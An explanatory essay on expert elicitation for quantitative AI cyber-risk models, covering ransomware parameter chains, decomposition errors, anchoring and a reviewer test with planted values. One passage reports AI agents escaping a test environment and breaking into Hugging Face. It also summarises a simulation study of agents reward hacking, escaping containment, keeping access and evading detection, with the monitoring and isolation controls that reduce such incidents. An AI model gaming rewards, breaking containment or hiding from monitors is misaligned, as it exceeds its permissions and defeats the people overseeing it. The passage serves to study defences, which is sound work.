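# Expert elicitation for estimating rare security events in quantitative AI risk models

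## Why AI risk models depend on expert judgement

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining numerical judgements, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject. Analysts use it when they don't have good enough data to calculate a number. In AI safety, they need it mainly for quantitative risk models. Such a model breaks a harmful scenario, such as a cyberattack in which criminals get help from an AI system, into numerical parameters, such as how many groups attempt this kind of attack or how often they get past a particular defence. It then combines the parameter values to estimate expected harm. Some of these values come from law enforcement agencies and security companies, but many come from experts because nobody has recorded the data the model needs.

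### The formula

For deliberate attacks the simplest model multiplies four parameters:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In an invented example, a hundred criminal groups each attack five companies a year, 3% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of harm. That makes 500 attempts, 15 expected successes and $3 million of expected harm a year (100 × 5 × 3% × $200,000). Expected harm is an average over many imagined years, and the harm in any single year may be much higher or lower.

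Because the parameters are multiplied together, changes in them compound. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, expected harm would rise from $3 million to $12 million. Errors compound in the same way, so an analyst who set all four parameters 50% too high would overstate the harm about fivefold.

Published models have the same structure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from one type of ransomware group, which locks and steals the data of small and medium-sized firms and demands payment. It multiplies 10 groups, 200 attempts per group, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of harm per success to get $102 million a year. The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at nine steps, with best estimates between 50% and 90%, each on the condition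 that the previous step worked. More than nine in ten attempts fail, even though each step is estimated to be at least as likely to succeed as to fail.

The $102 million is a baseline, the value when attackers get no real help from AI. Uplift is the change from the baseline when attackers use an AI system of a stated capability, such as the increase from $3 million to $12 million in the invented example.

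Modellers cannot observe the uplift from an AI system that nobody has yet used in an attack, so they look for a key risk indicator, which is a measurement of the system, such as a benchmark score, that serves as indirect evidence for a parameter's value. Controlled experiments, expert attempts to provoke harmful behaviour and incident reports could also provide evidence. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, chose benchmarks because they are cheap to run and comparable across systems, while experiments on one AI model go out of date when the next is released. However, no data connect a score on a set of hacking puzzles to the number of firms that criminals will rob, so that link has to come from expert judgement.

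### Rare per attempt, and rare altogether

Here, a rare security event is a deliberate harmful act that has happened so seldom, if ever, that nobody can estimate its frequency from records. Ransomware attacks on small firms do not qualify because, although each attempt will probably fail, there are so many attempts that many successes are on record. Murray and colleagues cite about 1,700 attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023 that used LockBit, a single brand of ransomware, and brought in $91 million in ransoms.

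A trail like that allows a check on the finished model. The same researchers scaled up their model's implied ransom income to all such criminals and got roughly $600 million a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million in actual ransom payments in 2024. The check is crude because it assumes that every criminal earns about the same, but it would have caught an error of a factor of a hundred.

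Sabotage of a large facility has no annual total to compare with a model's estimate. In one SaferAI scenario, a state-backed team cuts power to around a million customers of a major American electricity company. The researchers list four past incidents as historical examples, each a precedent for only part of the attack. Several years without such an attack would be weak evidence against an estimate of one in fifty years.

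Experts cannot estimate uplift as a multiple of the baseline for an attack that has never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking a uranium processing plant. The baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, so multiplying them by two or ten still gives zero. The expert has to estimate an absolute number, without past attacks as a reference.

### Why the records are thin

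Attackers publish little about themselves, and what they do publish is about attacks that worked. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can report only the attacks they noticed. So most failed attacks go unseen, although the formula requires data on them as much as on successful ones.

Modellers rely on judgement even for ransomware, where the record is comparatively rich. Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts per group per year in three ways. They derived a ceiling of about 150 from staffing and workload, 350 from counts of known victims divided by an assumed 10% chance of success, and 400 from the income a gang would need to keep its members motivated. They settled on 200, leaning towards the workload figure, with a range of 75 to 500.

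That choice is reasonable, but it is a judgement. The victim counts behind the 350 range from about three to six successes a year, some per convicted person and others per "affiliate", which can mean one criminal or a whole gang. A gang of ten would have some 35 successes a year if the counts are per person, but three to six if they are per gang. The finished model implies about 13, and no public statistic shows which figure is right.

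Sources also use the same term for different things. The researchers found one statistic of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. That would be about 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 people they believe carry out such attacks, so the figure presumably includes every hostile email or automated scan. The researchers also quote two estimates of the average ransom payment for companies of all sizes, about $550,000 and $3.9 million, from different sources and years.

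AI's contribution is even harder to measure. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues judge incident reports that involve AI too scarce to support robust quantitative analysis. Researchers can run controlled studies in which one group attempts a task with AI and another without, but these are expensive, cover only systems that already exist, and cannot be run with the most capable state attackers. The baseline without AI is also becoming harder to measure. Most of the statistics behind it date from the two or three years before criminals took up AI widely. As that use spreads, new records will mix attacks with and without AI help, so analysts will no longer be able to observe the baseline and will have to reconstruct it.

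### What SaferAI built, and what its experts did

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published its method and the cyber models together in December 2025. The method has six steps. The modellers first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. They then break each scenario into the four parameters of the formula, splitting the probability of success into steps. Third, they estimate the baseline, and fourth, they pick key risk indicators. Fifth, they have experts estimate each parameter for AI systems of increasing capability. Finally, they combine everything by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible totals. The modellers used this method to build nine cybercrime and espionage scenarios: invoice fraud by amateurs, data theft for extortion, the theft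 and sale of login details, attacks that overload a service, ransomware against small firms, ransomware against large firms, sabotage of small infrastructure, sabotage of large infrastructure, and espionage by a leading state.

Experts contribute to this process in three ways. Some help choose the scenarios, as four cybersecurity specialists did by going through the list with the modellers several times. Scenario selection gets less attention than the numbers but can matter more, because a scenario that is left out adds nothing to the total risk. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours kinds of attack that are already common, but argue that wholly new kinds are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. Other experts review values the modellers have drafted, with one expert for each baseline model. Still others supply their own values, as a panel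 of nine did for uplift.

That panel worked on a single scenario, ransomware against small firms. Language models prompted to answer as specialists produced the uplift estimates for the other eight scenarios, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. This is understandable, since a full panel takes weeks or months of skilled people's time, but it meant that the only human panel covered a comparatively well-documented scenario, while sabotage of infrastructure had no panel.

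### A model without elicited numbers

Modellers can also assume the values instead of eliciting them from experts. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) simulates this kind of event as a chain of five stages. A simulated run counts as an incident only if an agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escapes containment, gains usable access, keeps it, and goes undetected.

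With weak security controls, 2.5% of 100,000 runs ended in an incident, compared with 0.3% with strong controls at every layer. The researchers write that "all parameters are modeling assumptions" and present the results as a comparison between controls, not a forecast of how often such incidents will occur.

They also varied every coefficient by up to 25% in 300 trials, and the configuration with strong controls at every layer came out safest each time. The result could hardly have been different, because a change of 25% never turns a helpful control into a harmful one, and that configuration had the strongest setting for all four controls. The exercise does give a sense of the size of each control's effect within the model. For example, better monitoring alone cut incidents by more than half, while network isolation alone cut them by about a quarter.

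This may be enough for choosing between controls, but it cannot support a statement such as "expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year". That statement needs parameters that someone is prepared to defend as descriptions of the world, and where data are lacking, that person is an expert.

### Origins, and the present demand

Expert elicitation is older than AI safety. In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an institute with close ties to the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates in rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. In an early exercise about a rare security event, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount.

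Part of the approach comes from nuclear engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of fault trees, which work back from an accident to its possible causes, and event trees, which work forward from a first failure to its possible outcomes. The analysts split an accident that was too rare to count into smaller failures that they could observe or estimate, then multiplied their probabilities to estimate the accident's. Expert elicitation became common in the nuclear industry for parameters with too little data, and SaferAI cites that precedent for its own use of expert panels. But Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical method assumes analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail, which suits a reactor better than a general-purpose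 AI system working in open-ended conditions. Security events also differ from equipment failures because attackers choose when to act.

Regulators now want this kind of analysis from AI developers. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm, including cyber offence. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On 29 August, the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, including a set on safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

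Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. Its Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. The Code does not define the state of the art in risk modelling, and Jackson and colleagues, who convened 22 specialists to discuss it, report no consensus. They find California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, similarly vague about method. SaferAI's models are among the few worked examples a developer could copy, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the models' exact numbers for decisions yet.

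## Turning a rare event into questions an expert can answer

No expert knows how likely it is that a state-backed team will cut power to a million Americans next year, but a specialist in grid security might have a reasonable view on, for example, how often a team already inside a utility's office network would go on to reach its control systems. Modellers therefore replace the original question with a chain of narrower ones, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The chain covers only one parameter of the risk formula, the probability that an attempt succeeds.

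### The chain

If an attack needs several steps and fails when any one of them fails, its probability of success is

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". Three steps with chances of 60%, 50% and 80% give 24%.

Each step's probability should be conditional on the attacker having passed the earlier steps. This condition is easy to overlook, but it can change the result a great deal. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and pass any step 90% of the time, while the other half pass 30% of the time. The average chance of passing a step is 60%, and multiplying that across five steps gives 7.8%. In fact, 29.6% of attackers pass all five, almost four times as many. Most of those who pass step 1 are skilled, so the chance of passing step 2 is 75%, and it keeps rising at later steps. An expert who pictures attackers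 in general will therefore give too low an estimate for every step after the first.

Murray and colleagues shorten the condition by asking experts to assume only that the previous step worked. This shortcut is exact when the steps come in a fixed order, because an attack cannot reach the fifth step without passing the first four. But real attackers may change the order or repeat a step, and the researchers ask for a single probability that covers all the repeats. If a step with an 80% chance of success has to work three times, the combined chance is 51% when every repeat is as hard as the first attempt, but 72% when the attacker can reuse the method and each repeat has a 95% chance. The expert has to work this out in their head, which the researchers list as a weakness of their approach. They also treat each step as a success or failure, although a real attacker may partly succeed and leave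 traces that make a later step harder.

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 goals ("tactics") and the methods for reaching them ("techniques"). A step goes into the model only if failing at it would end the attack. Preparation often gets a probability of 100%, because an attacker who fails to prepare never makes an attempt, and the model counts this as fewer attempts. The researchers decided against mapping the routes through one typical network in detail because no single network represents a whole class of victims, data at that level are sparse, and experts would have had to estimate far too many numbers.

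### Alternative routes

Some steps offer the attacker more than one method. If method A works 30% of the time and method B 20%, the attacker's chance of completing the step depends on how the two methods relate.

| Rule | When it applies | Calculation | Chance that the step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both | 0.30 × 0.20 | 6% |
| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.20 | 44% |
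| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20, if three in four attackers pick A | 27.5% |

The OR rule subtracts the cases in which both methods would work, to avoid counting them twice. It is correct only if the methods succeed or fail independently. If B works only against victims where A would have worked anyway, trying both gains the attacker nothing and the answer is 30%. CHOICE also needs the share of attackers who pick each method, which is a judgement about what attackers prefer.

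The OR rule gives too high a probability when routes share a step. Suppose two routes begin with the same step, which has a 50% chance of success, and each then needs one further step with a 40% chance. Each route works 20% of the time, and applying the OR rule to those totals gives 36%. The correct figure is 32%, because failure at the shared step closes both routes. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps directly.

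Modellers usually account for routes they did not list by adding a "leak" term, a small probability that the step succeeds in some other way. A leak of 5% would raise the 44% in the table to 46.8%. Murray and colleagues accept that they have not included every route, but they set the leak to zero for simplicity. Other things being equal, that makes their estimates too low, and it is harder to know by how much when an attack has less history.

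### Wording the question about AI

To estimate uplift, experts have to assess AI systems that may not exist yet. Murray and colleagues ask them how likely a given step is to succeed if a particular task is the hardest the AI can solve. A task counts as the hardest if the AI solves it more than nine times out of ten, also solves easier tasks, and mostly fails at harder ones. The researchers also encourage experts to consider what else such an AI could probably do, not only the skill the task requires.

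The tasks come from two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench consists of real software flaws, which the researchers ranked by difficulty with the help of a language model. For each parameter, experts give estimates for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. These estimates form a curve. Modellers can read a value off it for any AI system once they know its benchmark score, so experts don't have to predict how fast AI will improve.

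The drawback is that real systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result Murray and colleagues knew of came from an agent that had solved the tasks they ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. To place it on their scale, they added up the ranks to get 113. The ranks of the first 14 tasks add up to 105, the highest total that does not exceed 113, so they treated the agent as an AI whose hardest solved task was number 14. It had solved only two of the first 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones. A benchmark can also be a poor guide to a particular step. When the ransomware panel reached the step at which the victim pays, many experts found it hard to infer anything about negotiation from a hacking puzzle.

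The researchers' most detailed wording is in their instructions for language models that stand in for experts. The instructions specify the attacker, the target and the step, and define the answer as an average over attempts that differ in the attacker's skill and the victim's defences. They also explain that the range around the answer should express uncertainty about that average, not variation between victims. Without this explanation, experts often confuse the two, and experts who agree completely may give very different ranges. One might give 20% to 90% because some firms are much easier to attack than others, while another might give 45% to 55% because she is confident about the average.

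The ransomware model has ten parameters that need uplift estimates, so each expert gives 50 answers per round, with ranges and reasons. To limit the number of questions, the researchers skip steps whose baseline probability is 85% or more, because these have little room to rise. Raising a step from 85% to 100% would make attacks succeed at most 1.18 times as often, whereas raising one from 50% to 100% could double the rate.

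The rule is sensible for one step, but the effects of omitting several steps multiply. The panel estimated uplift for six of the ransomware model's nine steps, presumably because the other three had baselines between 85% and 90%. Omitting those three gave each expert 15 fewer questions to answer per round. But if AI made success certain at all three, attacks would succeed between 1.4 and 1.6 times as often, and the model would not include any of that increase.

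### How errors multiply

If an event requires twelve steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 6.9%. If an expert instead estimates each step at 88%, a relative error of 10%, the result is 21.6%. That is 3.1 times too high, although no single answer looks unreasonable.

Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each of the twelve answers is as likely to be 10% too low as 10% too high, independently of the others, the total will typically be off by a factor of about 1.4. Errors in the same direction are a larger danger. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of the technique, reports that multiplication is especially sensitive to them. An expert who overestimates attackers will probably do so at every step.

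*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, an online review, lists three writers who argue that multiplying the probabilities of each step reliably underestimates the probability of an event. This may be partly because people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. If the true chance at each of twelve steps is 95%, the attack succeeds 54% of the time, but an expert who answers 80% for every step will arrive at 6.9%. The estimate will also be too low if experts forget to condition each step on the success of earlier ones, or if the model leaves out possible routes to the event.

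The parameters also tend to rise and fall together. Jackson and colleagues write that modellers' usual assumption of independence is "rarely justified", because an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. Asking every question for a stated level of AI capability removes some of this dependence by holding capability fixed, but not all of it. For example, more groups would presumably attempt an attack that works more often, but in SaferAI's models the number of attackers does not depend on the chance of success.

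Adding the missing links would require many more estimates, at least one for each link that modellers include. Five parameters have 10 possible pairs, and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that these extra estimates can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding the links.

### How finely to split

The main reason to split a question finely is that each part becomes easier to judge. An expert estimating one broad probability must weigh many things at once, while a narrow question can often be matched to a statistic or a benchmark. Splitting also shows where an attack is most likely to fail. If an attack has one step with a 50% chance of success and another with a 90% chance, AI help that raises the weaker step to 75% makes attacks succeed 1.5 times as often, while help that raises the stronger step to 100% increases successes by only 11%. Defenders can use this information,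 which a single overall estimate would not contain.

Splitting a broad step into narrower ones has drawbacks besides adding questions. An expert who judges a broad step draws on everything they know about how it turns out, including routes they could not list. Murray and colleagues point out that modellers who spell out the routes will inevitably miss some. Experts may also picture different mechanisms behind the same narrow question. In the ransomware panel, estimates for one step varied widely, and discussion revealed that attackers could complete it either by technical means or by deceiving people, with AI helping differently in each case. If one expert is thinking of deception and another of a technical flaw, their combined answers may describe an attack that neither imagined.

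Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when an expert can judge it, or when choosing its parts would introduce more error than judging it whole. The second case typically arises when there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how attackers carry it out. Murray and colleagues tend to use broad steps for state attackers, whose methods are often unknown.

The specialists convened by Jackson and colleagues were sceptical of fine detail where data are poor, because it can give a false sense of accuracy. They also saw many current models as lower bounds on risk, since modellers always leave out some scenarios. A lower bound can help compare two defences, but it cannot show that a system is safe.

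One critic of SaferAI's models argued, in an online exchange with the researchers, that it would probably be better to describe the AI system to cybersecurity experts and ask them directly for the median annual damage. Experts who think about the total can allow for things the chain of steps leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and defenders spending more once losses mount. The critic also doubted that agreement on narrow questions counts for much. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they disagree with how the modellers combined the steps, and the finished model hides that disagreement.

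The researchers replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier to reason about. They think a broad question leaves each expert to imagine a different scenario, which mixes differences in interpretation with differences in judgement. They also want to know where the risk comes from, not just how large it is. But they conceded that they might lose the gain from better answers when they combine them, and that they had not compared the two approaches because they lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

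The critic is right that a fixed chain cannot represent feedback between attackers and defenders, but experts may not account for it correctly in their heads either. A panel could estimate the total first and then work through the chain, which would add only a few questions to the 50. For an attack that has never happened, comparing the two answers would not show which was right, but a large gap would warn that at least one is wrong.

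### What experiments have found

The classic experiments used quantities that the researchers could look up. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly assigned 151 people to receive either a whole problem or the same problem in parts. Those who worked with the parts made better estimates, especially where they knew little about the subject.

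Later results were more mixed. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested ten problems on 280 people. Six problems had answers in the millions or billions, and decomposition improved accuracy on five of them. Direct guesses of the yearly number of American car accidents were off by a factor of 93 on average, compared with 1.9 for estimates built up from parts. The other four problems had small answers, and decomposition reduced accuracy on three of them. For yearly immigration from Argentina to the United States, the average error grew from a factor of 5 to 47. The parts of that problem were no easier to guess than the whole, so splitting it added more errors to multiply.

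The experiment's result is encouraging for rare security events, which are also extreme and unfamiliar. But participants estimated a quantity rather than a probability in all ten problems, and they had volunteered by answering an advertisement in a student newspaper. The experiment supports splitting up the yearly harm, or the number of attempts, more than splitting one attack into nine or twelve conditional steps.

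Splitting does not seem to correct overconfidence either. In the two experiments of *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, advanced programming students estimated how long their own projects would take, both as a whole and task by task. Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1% tails of the students' estimates, and breaking the projects into tasks made no difference. A procedure that led the students to set generous upper and lower limits helped.

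*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment closer to the security problem, in which 96 participants forecast other people's decisions. One question was whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave a direct probability. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which she would act and the chance of success she would actually have. If her estimated chance of success is higher than that minimum, she should be more likely than not to act.

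About 30% of the direct answers conflicted with the participant's own answers to the parts, and nearly 64% of participants contradicted themselves at least once. When the researchers repeated the direct question, 30% of participants changed their answer, which removed only a few of the contradictions. People can therefore hold a view of the whole that does not follow from their view of the parts, so an expert's estimate depends partly on which one the modellers ask for. These results do not show which set of answers was more accurate.

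Psychologists have found a similar dependence when a question lists alternatives. People tend to judge an event more probable when the question spells out the ways it could happen than when it names only the event, an effect known as unpacking. An expert might give a 30% chance that an attacker gets in "by any route". Asked separately about four named routes and "any other", the expert might answer 15%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%, which the OR rule combines into 38%. The list may have reminded the expert of a real possibility, in which case 38% is the better estimate. But people find it hard to tell small probabilities from zero, and an expert who gives every named route a few per cent out of caution will raise the total each time the modellers add a route. Long chains of steps tend to lower the estimate instead, so modellers can move the final estimate up or down by the way they draw the diagram.

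## Experts checking values the modellers have drafted

After drawing the chain of steps, the modellers need a number for every link. For the baseline, SaferAI's researchers wrote the numbers and then asked a specialist to check them. Checking a draft takes a specialist much less time than estimating every parameter, so one project can do it for nine models. But the specialist starts from other people's numbers, which makes it hard to tell how much of the finished model reflects expert judgement and how much reflects the modellers'.

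### What the reviewer reads

For each parameter, the modellers draft a low value, a most likely value, a high value and a written rationale. The low and high values mark the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the modellers are 90% confident that the true figure lies between them. In the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues drafted 48 numbers for the reviewer to judge, three for each of twelve probabilities and four quantities (the number of criminal groups, the attempts per group, the ransom and the cost of recovery).

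Experts can often challenge the reasoning behind a number more easily than the number itself. The modellers estimated ten criminal groups, for example, by starting from about 700 "affiliates", who rent ransomware from its developers and carry out the attacks. They assumed that about 200 of these are groups of around ten people, and that 40% of those groups attack firms of the right size. Of the remaining groups, they kept the 40% that both lock and steal data, and then the 29% that break in by the route the scenario covers.

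The second 40% is the most open to dispute. Three security companies had reported that attackers stole data in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, while another source found a second form of extortion in about 41%. The modellers chose the lower figure because it was the most directly usable. If a reviewer had persuaded them to use 80%, the estimated number of groups and the estimated annual damage would both have doubled. A reviewer who looked only at the result, ten groups with a range of 1 to 40, would have had little reason to object.

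A specialist with experience of the relevant kind of attack reads the whole model at least once, and the modellers revise it in response to the comments. When a reviewer suggested a change to a baseline value, Murray and colleagues "typically" accepted it. They do not report how many changes they made or how large the changes were, and they give no rule for rejecting a suggestion. A reader of the ransomware model therefore cannot tell which of its 48 numbers a specialist changed, endorsed, or had no opinion about.

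The missing record matters because the researchers rely on review as a safeguard against poor data. The human panel and the language models that estimated uplift both saw the baseline values before estimating, so if a reviewer lets a bad baseline through, later estimators will probably start from it.

### A test with planted errors

To test one reviewer, Murray and colleagues replaced three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model with values they did not believe, and rewrote the rationales to match. They told him only that the model might contain false values.

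| Step | Modellers' own value (range) | Planted value (range) | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution: running the attackers' code on the victim's machines | 50% (20–90%) | 85% (60–95%) | Probably a little high; suggests 60% (40–80%) |
| Privilege escalation: gaining an administrator's rights | 70% (25–90%) | 90% (50–98%) | Also a little high; no number |
| Collection: gathering the files to steal | 90% (75–95%) | 25% (10–40%) | Would not expect this to stop attackers; no number |

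He objected to all three, each time in the right direction. The researchers conclude that, at least for cyber risk, "the process works as planned".

The test was sensible, and the reviewer did well on it. It was harder than it looks because the planted rationales were persuasive. In their genuine notes on execution, the modellers took the fact that 6% of one security company's alerts concerned suspicious scripts as a sign that defenders can detect this step. In the planted rationale, they used the same figure as a sign that defenders find such scripts hard to spot. A reviewer who only checked whether the argument supported the number could have accepted either version, so this one probably drew on his own knowledge of how these attacks work.

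However, the test is too small to support a strong conclusion. A reviewer who notices errors of this size 60% of the time would catch all three about once in five attempts, and one who notices them 40% of the time about once in sixteen. The result therefore suggests that the reviewer is not very poor, but it does not rule out a mediocre one. The test also covered only one reviewer, while the nine baseline models needed nine reviews.

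The warning probably helped him, because someone who expects planted errors reads differently from someone asked to look over colleagues' work. The other reviewers presumably had no such warning. Murray and colleagues also do not report what he said about the nine values they left unchanged. If he called half of those a little high too, his objections to the values for execution and privilege escalation would mean much less. Only his objection to the collection value would stand out, because there he had to argue for a higher one.

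All three errors were also large, the smallest being a change from 70% to 90%. Many small errors in the same direction can distort an estimate just as much, so it is probably more important to know whether a reviewer would notice a 70% that had become 77%, which the test did not show. The researchers also altered only probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. The test did not cover numbers of groups or attempts, which can be wrong by a much larger factor.

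Their scoring of the answers has a further problem. They counted a response as a success if it suggested that the reviewer's belief lay closer to the original value than to the planted one. For execution it clearly did, since 60% is 10 points from the original and 25 from the planted value. For collection, he described a step that rarely stops anyone, which also points to the original. But for privilege escalation, the halfway point between the two values is 80%, and someone who finds 90% "a little high" might well have 85% in mind, which is closer to the planted value. The modellers could have settled this by asking him for a number.

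### When errors cancel

The planted errors partly offset each other. The three original probabilities multiply to 31.5% (50% × 70% × 90%), while the planted ones multiply to 19.1% (85% × 90% × 25%). In the published ransomware model, which has the same three original values, the planted values would lower the overall chance of success from 6.4% to 3.9% and the annual damage from $102 million to about $62 million. The two increases alone would have multiplied both figures by 2.2.

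So three large mistakes would have lowered the total by only about 40%, and the researchers' comparison with actual ransom payments would probably have missed them. With the planted values, their model would have implied payments of about $360 million a year instead of roughly $600 million. That is still within a factor of 2.3 of the outside estimate, which is a respectable match for such a crude check.

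A good correction can make the total less accurate. Suppose the modellers had not known which values were false and had adopted only the change that came with a number, lowering execution from 85% to 60%. The product of the three steps would have fallen from 19.1% to 13.5%, even further from the original 31.5%, because the error in execution had partly offset the error in collection. Modellers who accept suggestions one at a time, and leave vague remarks for later, can make the total less accurate this way without noticing.

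In some models, the total cannot serve as a check on the values behind it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contains a cyber model that starts from an assumed $500 billion of cybercrime a year and divides it among ten kinds of attack. One is account takeover, with 80 million attempts a year, a 10% chance of success and a cost of $10,000 per success, which makes $80 billion. Doubling the chance of success and halving the cost would give the same $80 billion, so the sum cannot reveal a mistake in either, and validation has to mean checking the individual values. The modeller presents these values as illustrative assumptions and warns against using them without independent validation in decisions to release an AI system.

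### Anchoring

Anchoring is a bias in which seeing a number shifts a person's own estimate towards it. In the best-known demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune spin and said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

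Researchers often express the strength of the effect as a ratio:

anchoring index = difference between the two groups' answers ÷ difference between the two anchors

The anchoring index here is 20 ÷ 55, or 36%. An index of zero would mean that the anchor had no effect, and 100% that people repeated it. Anchors affect experts too. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents walk through a house and then value it. The agents gave higher valuations when the researchers had put a higher asking price in their information pack.

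A drafted parameter is a more persuasive anchor than a random number because informed people produced it and gave their reasons. Moving towards it is partly rational, since a reviewer who would have said 40% may learn something from a careful argument for 50%. But anchoring makes agreement ambiguous to readers of the finished model. A reviewer who leaves 50% unchanged may independently believe it, or may have been inclined to say 30% but not found 50% unreasonable enough to dispute.

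The test with planted errors may show this effect. The modellers had raised the value for execution from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. Perhaps he believed 60%. But if the planted value moved his answer 30% of the way towards 85%, his own estimate before reading the draft was about 49%, almost exactly the original value. One answer can't separate these explanations. The modellers would need several reviewers, and would have to give some a high draft and others a low one. The published ransomware model still uses 50%, which is defensible because the reviewer was responding to a draft that the modellers knew to be false.

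Murray and colleagues acknowledge that giving experts a finished baseline may bias the experts' estimates towards it, which would not happen if the experts had built the model. For future work, they suggest a more resource-intensive alternative in which many experts build their own models and then reach some consensus.

Independent models would show how far specialists differ before anyone influences them, but building them would take a lot of work. The ransomware baseline alone uses pages of statistics about gangs, victims and defences, which each expert would have to collect or at least weigh up. Requiring a consensus at the end could also undo much of the benefit by replacing the spread of opinion with a single negotiated figure. Experts who read the same public sources can agree and all be wrong, a problem Murray and colleagues concede applies to comparing independent methods in general.

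The same project includes a small, more independent check. To test the language model's ranking of benchmark tasks by difficulty, the researchers gave experts the task descriptions and asked for their own rankings. They report a high correlation between the experts' rankings and the model's. If they had shown the experts the model's ranking and invited corrections, agreement would have been much weaker evidence that the ranking was accurate.

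Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the non-profit research centre GovAI, applied the same idea to the parameters of a risk model in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They estimated how much damage self-spreading malicious programs could do if AI made the hardest part of writing them easier. They made their own estimates and also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. As background, they sent respondents a 16-page version of their report, leaving out their own probabilities and the reasons for them to avoid anchoring.

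In the first wave, 8 experts and 13 superforecasters answered. The two groups and the researchers broadly agreed on the order of magnitude of the risk, but there was a lot of disagreement about particular parameters, such as how willing states would be to release a worm. A single reviewer commenting on a finished model could not have revealed this disagreement. The background document still influenced the respondents, because the researchers chose which history and arguments went into it.

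The modellers left damage per attack out of the survey and estimated it themselves, because they judged that it depends more on economics than on knowledge of cybersecurity. That is reasonable, but every risk estimate from the model, whether it uses the experts' answers or the superforecasters', then contains the same damage figure and shares any error in it. The error could be large, since their estimates for past attacks are about $1 billion and $10 billion, and they think worse versions of the same attacks could plausibly have cost around $100 billion. They did ask respondents separately for total expected damage, which let people apply their own views of the harm.

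A reviewer could write down their own values for the four or five parameters that affect the result most before opening the model and seeing the modellers' figures. This would take less work than this survey and add perhaps an hour to a review of the finished draft. It would not replace a panel, but it would give the modellers a few expert estimates that their draft had not influenced.

### What an adoption rate can show

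The adoption rate is the share of reviewers' proposed changes that the modellers put into the model. "Typically accepted" suggests a high rate, but a high rate doesn't by itself show that the review process was sound. It could mean that the reviewers were good, that the drafts were weak, or that the modellers deferred to the only specialist they had asked.

Anchoring can also raise the adoption rate, because reviewers who stay close to the draft values propose small changes, which are easy to accept. The rate could therefore be higher when reviewers hardly influence the model than when they dispute its values.

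The adoption rate also gives every change equal weight and ignores anything the reviewer did not mention. If one reviewer proposes lowering two steps, from 90% to 85% and from 85% to 80%, and the modellers adopt both changes, the adoption rate is 100% and the estimated damage falls by 11%. If another reviewer proposes five changes and the modellers adopt three, doubling the number of groups, raising one step from 50% to 60% and lowering another from 65% to 60%, the adoption rate is 60% but the estimated damage more than doubles.

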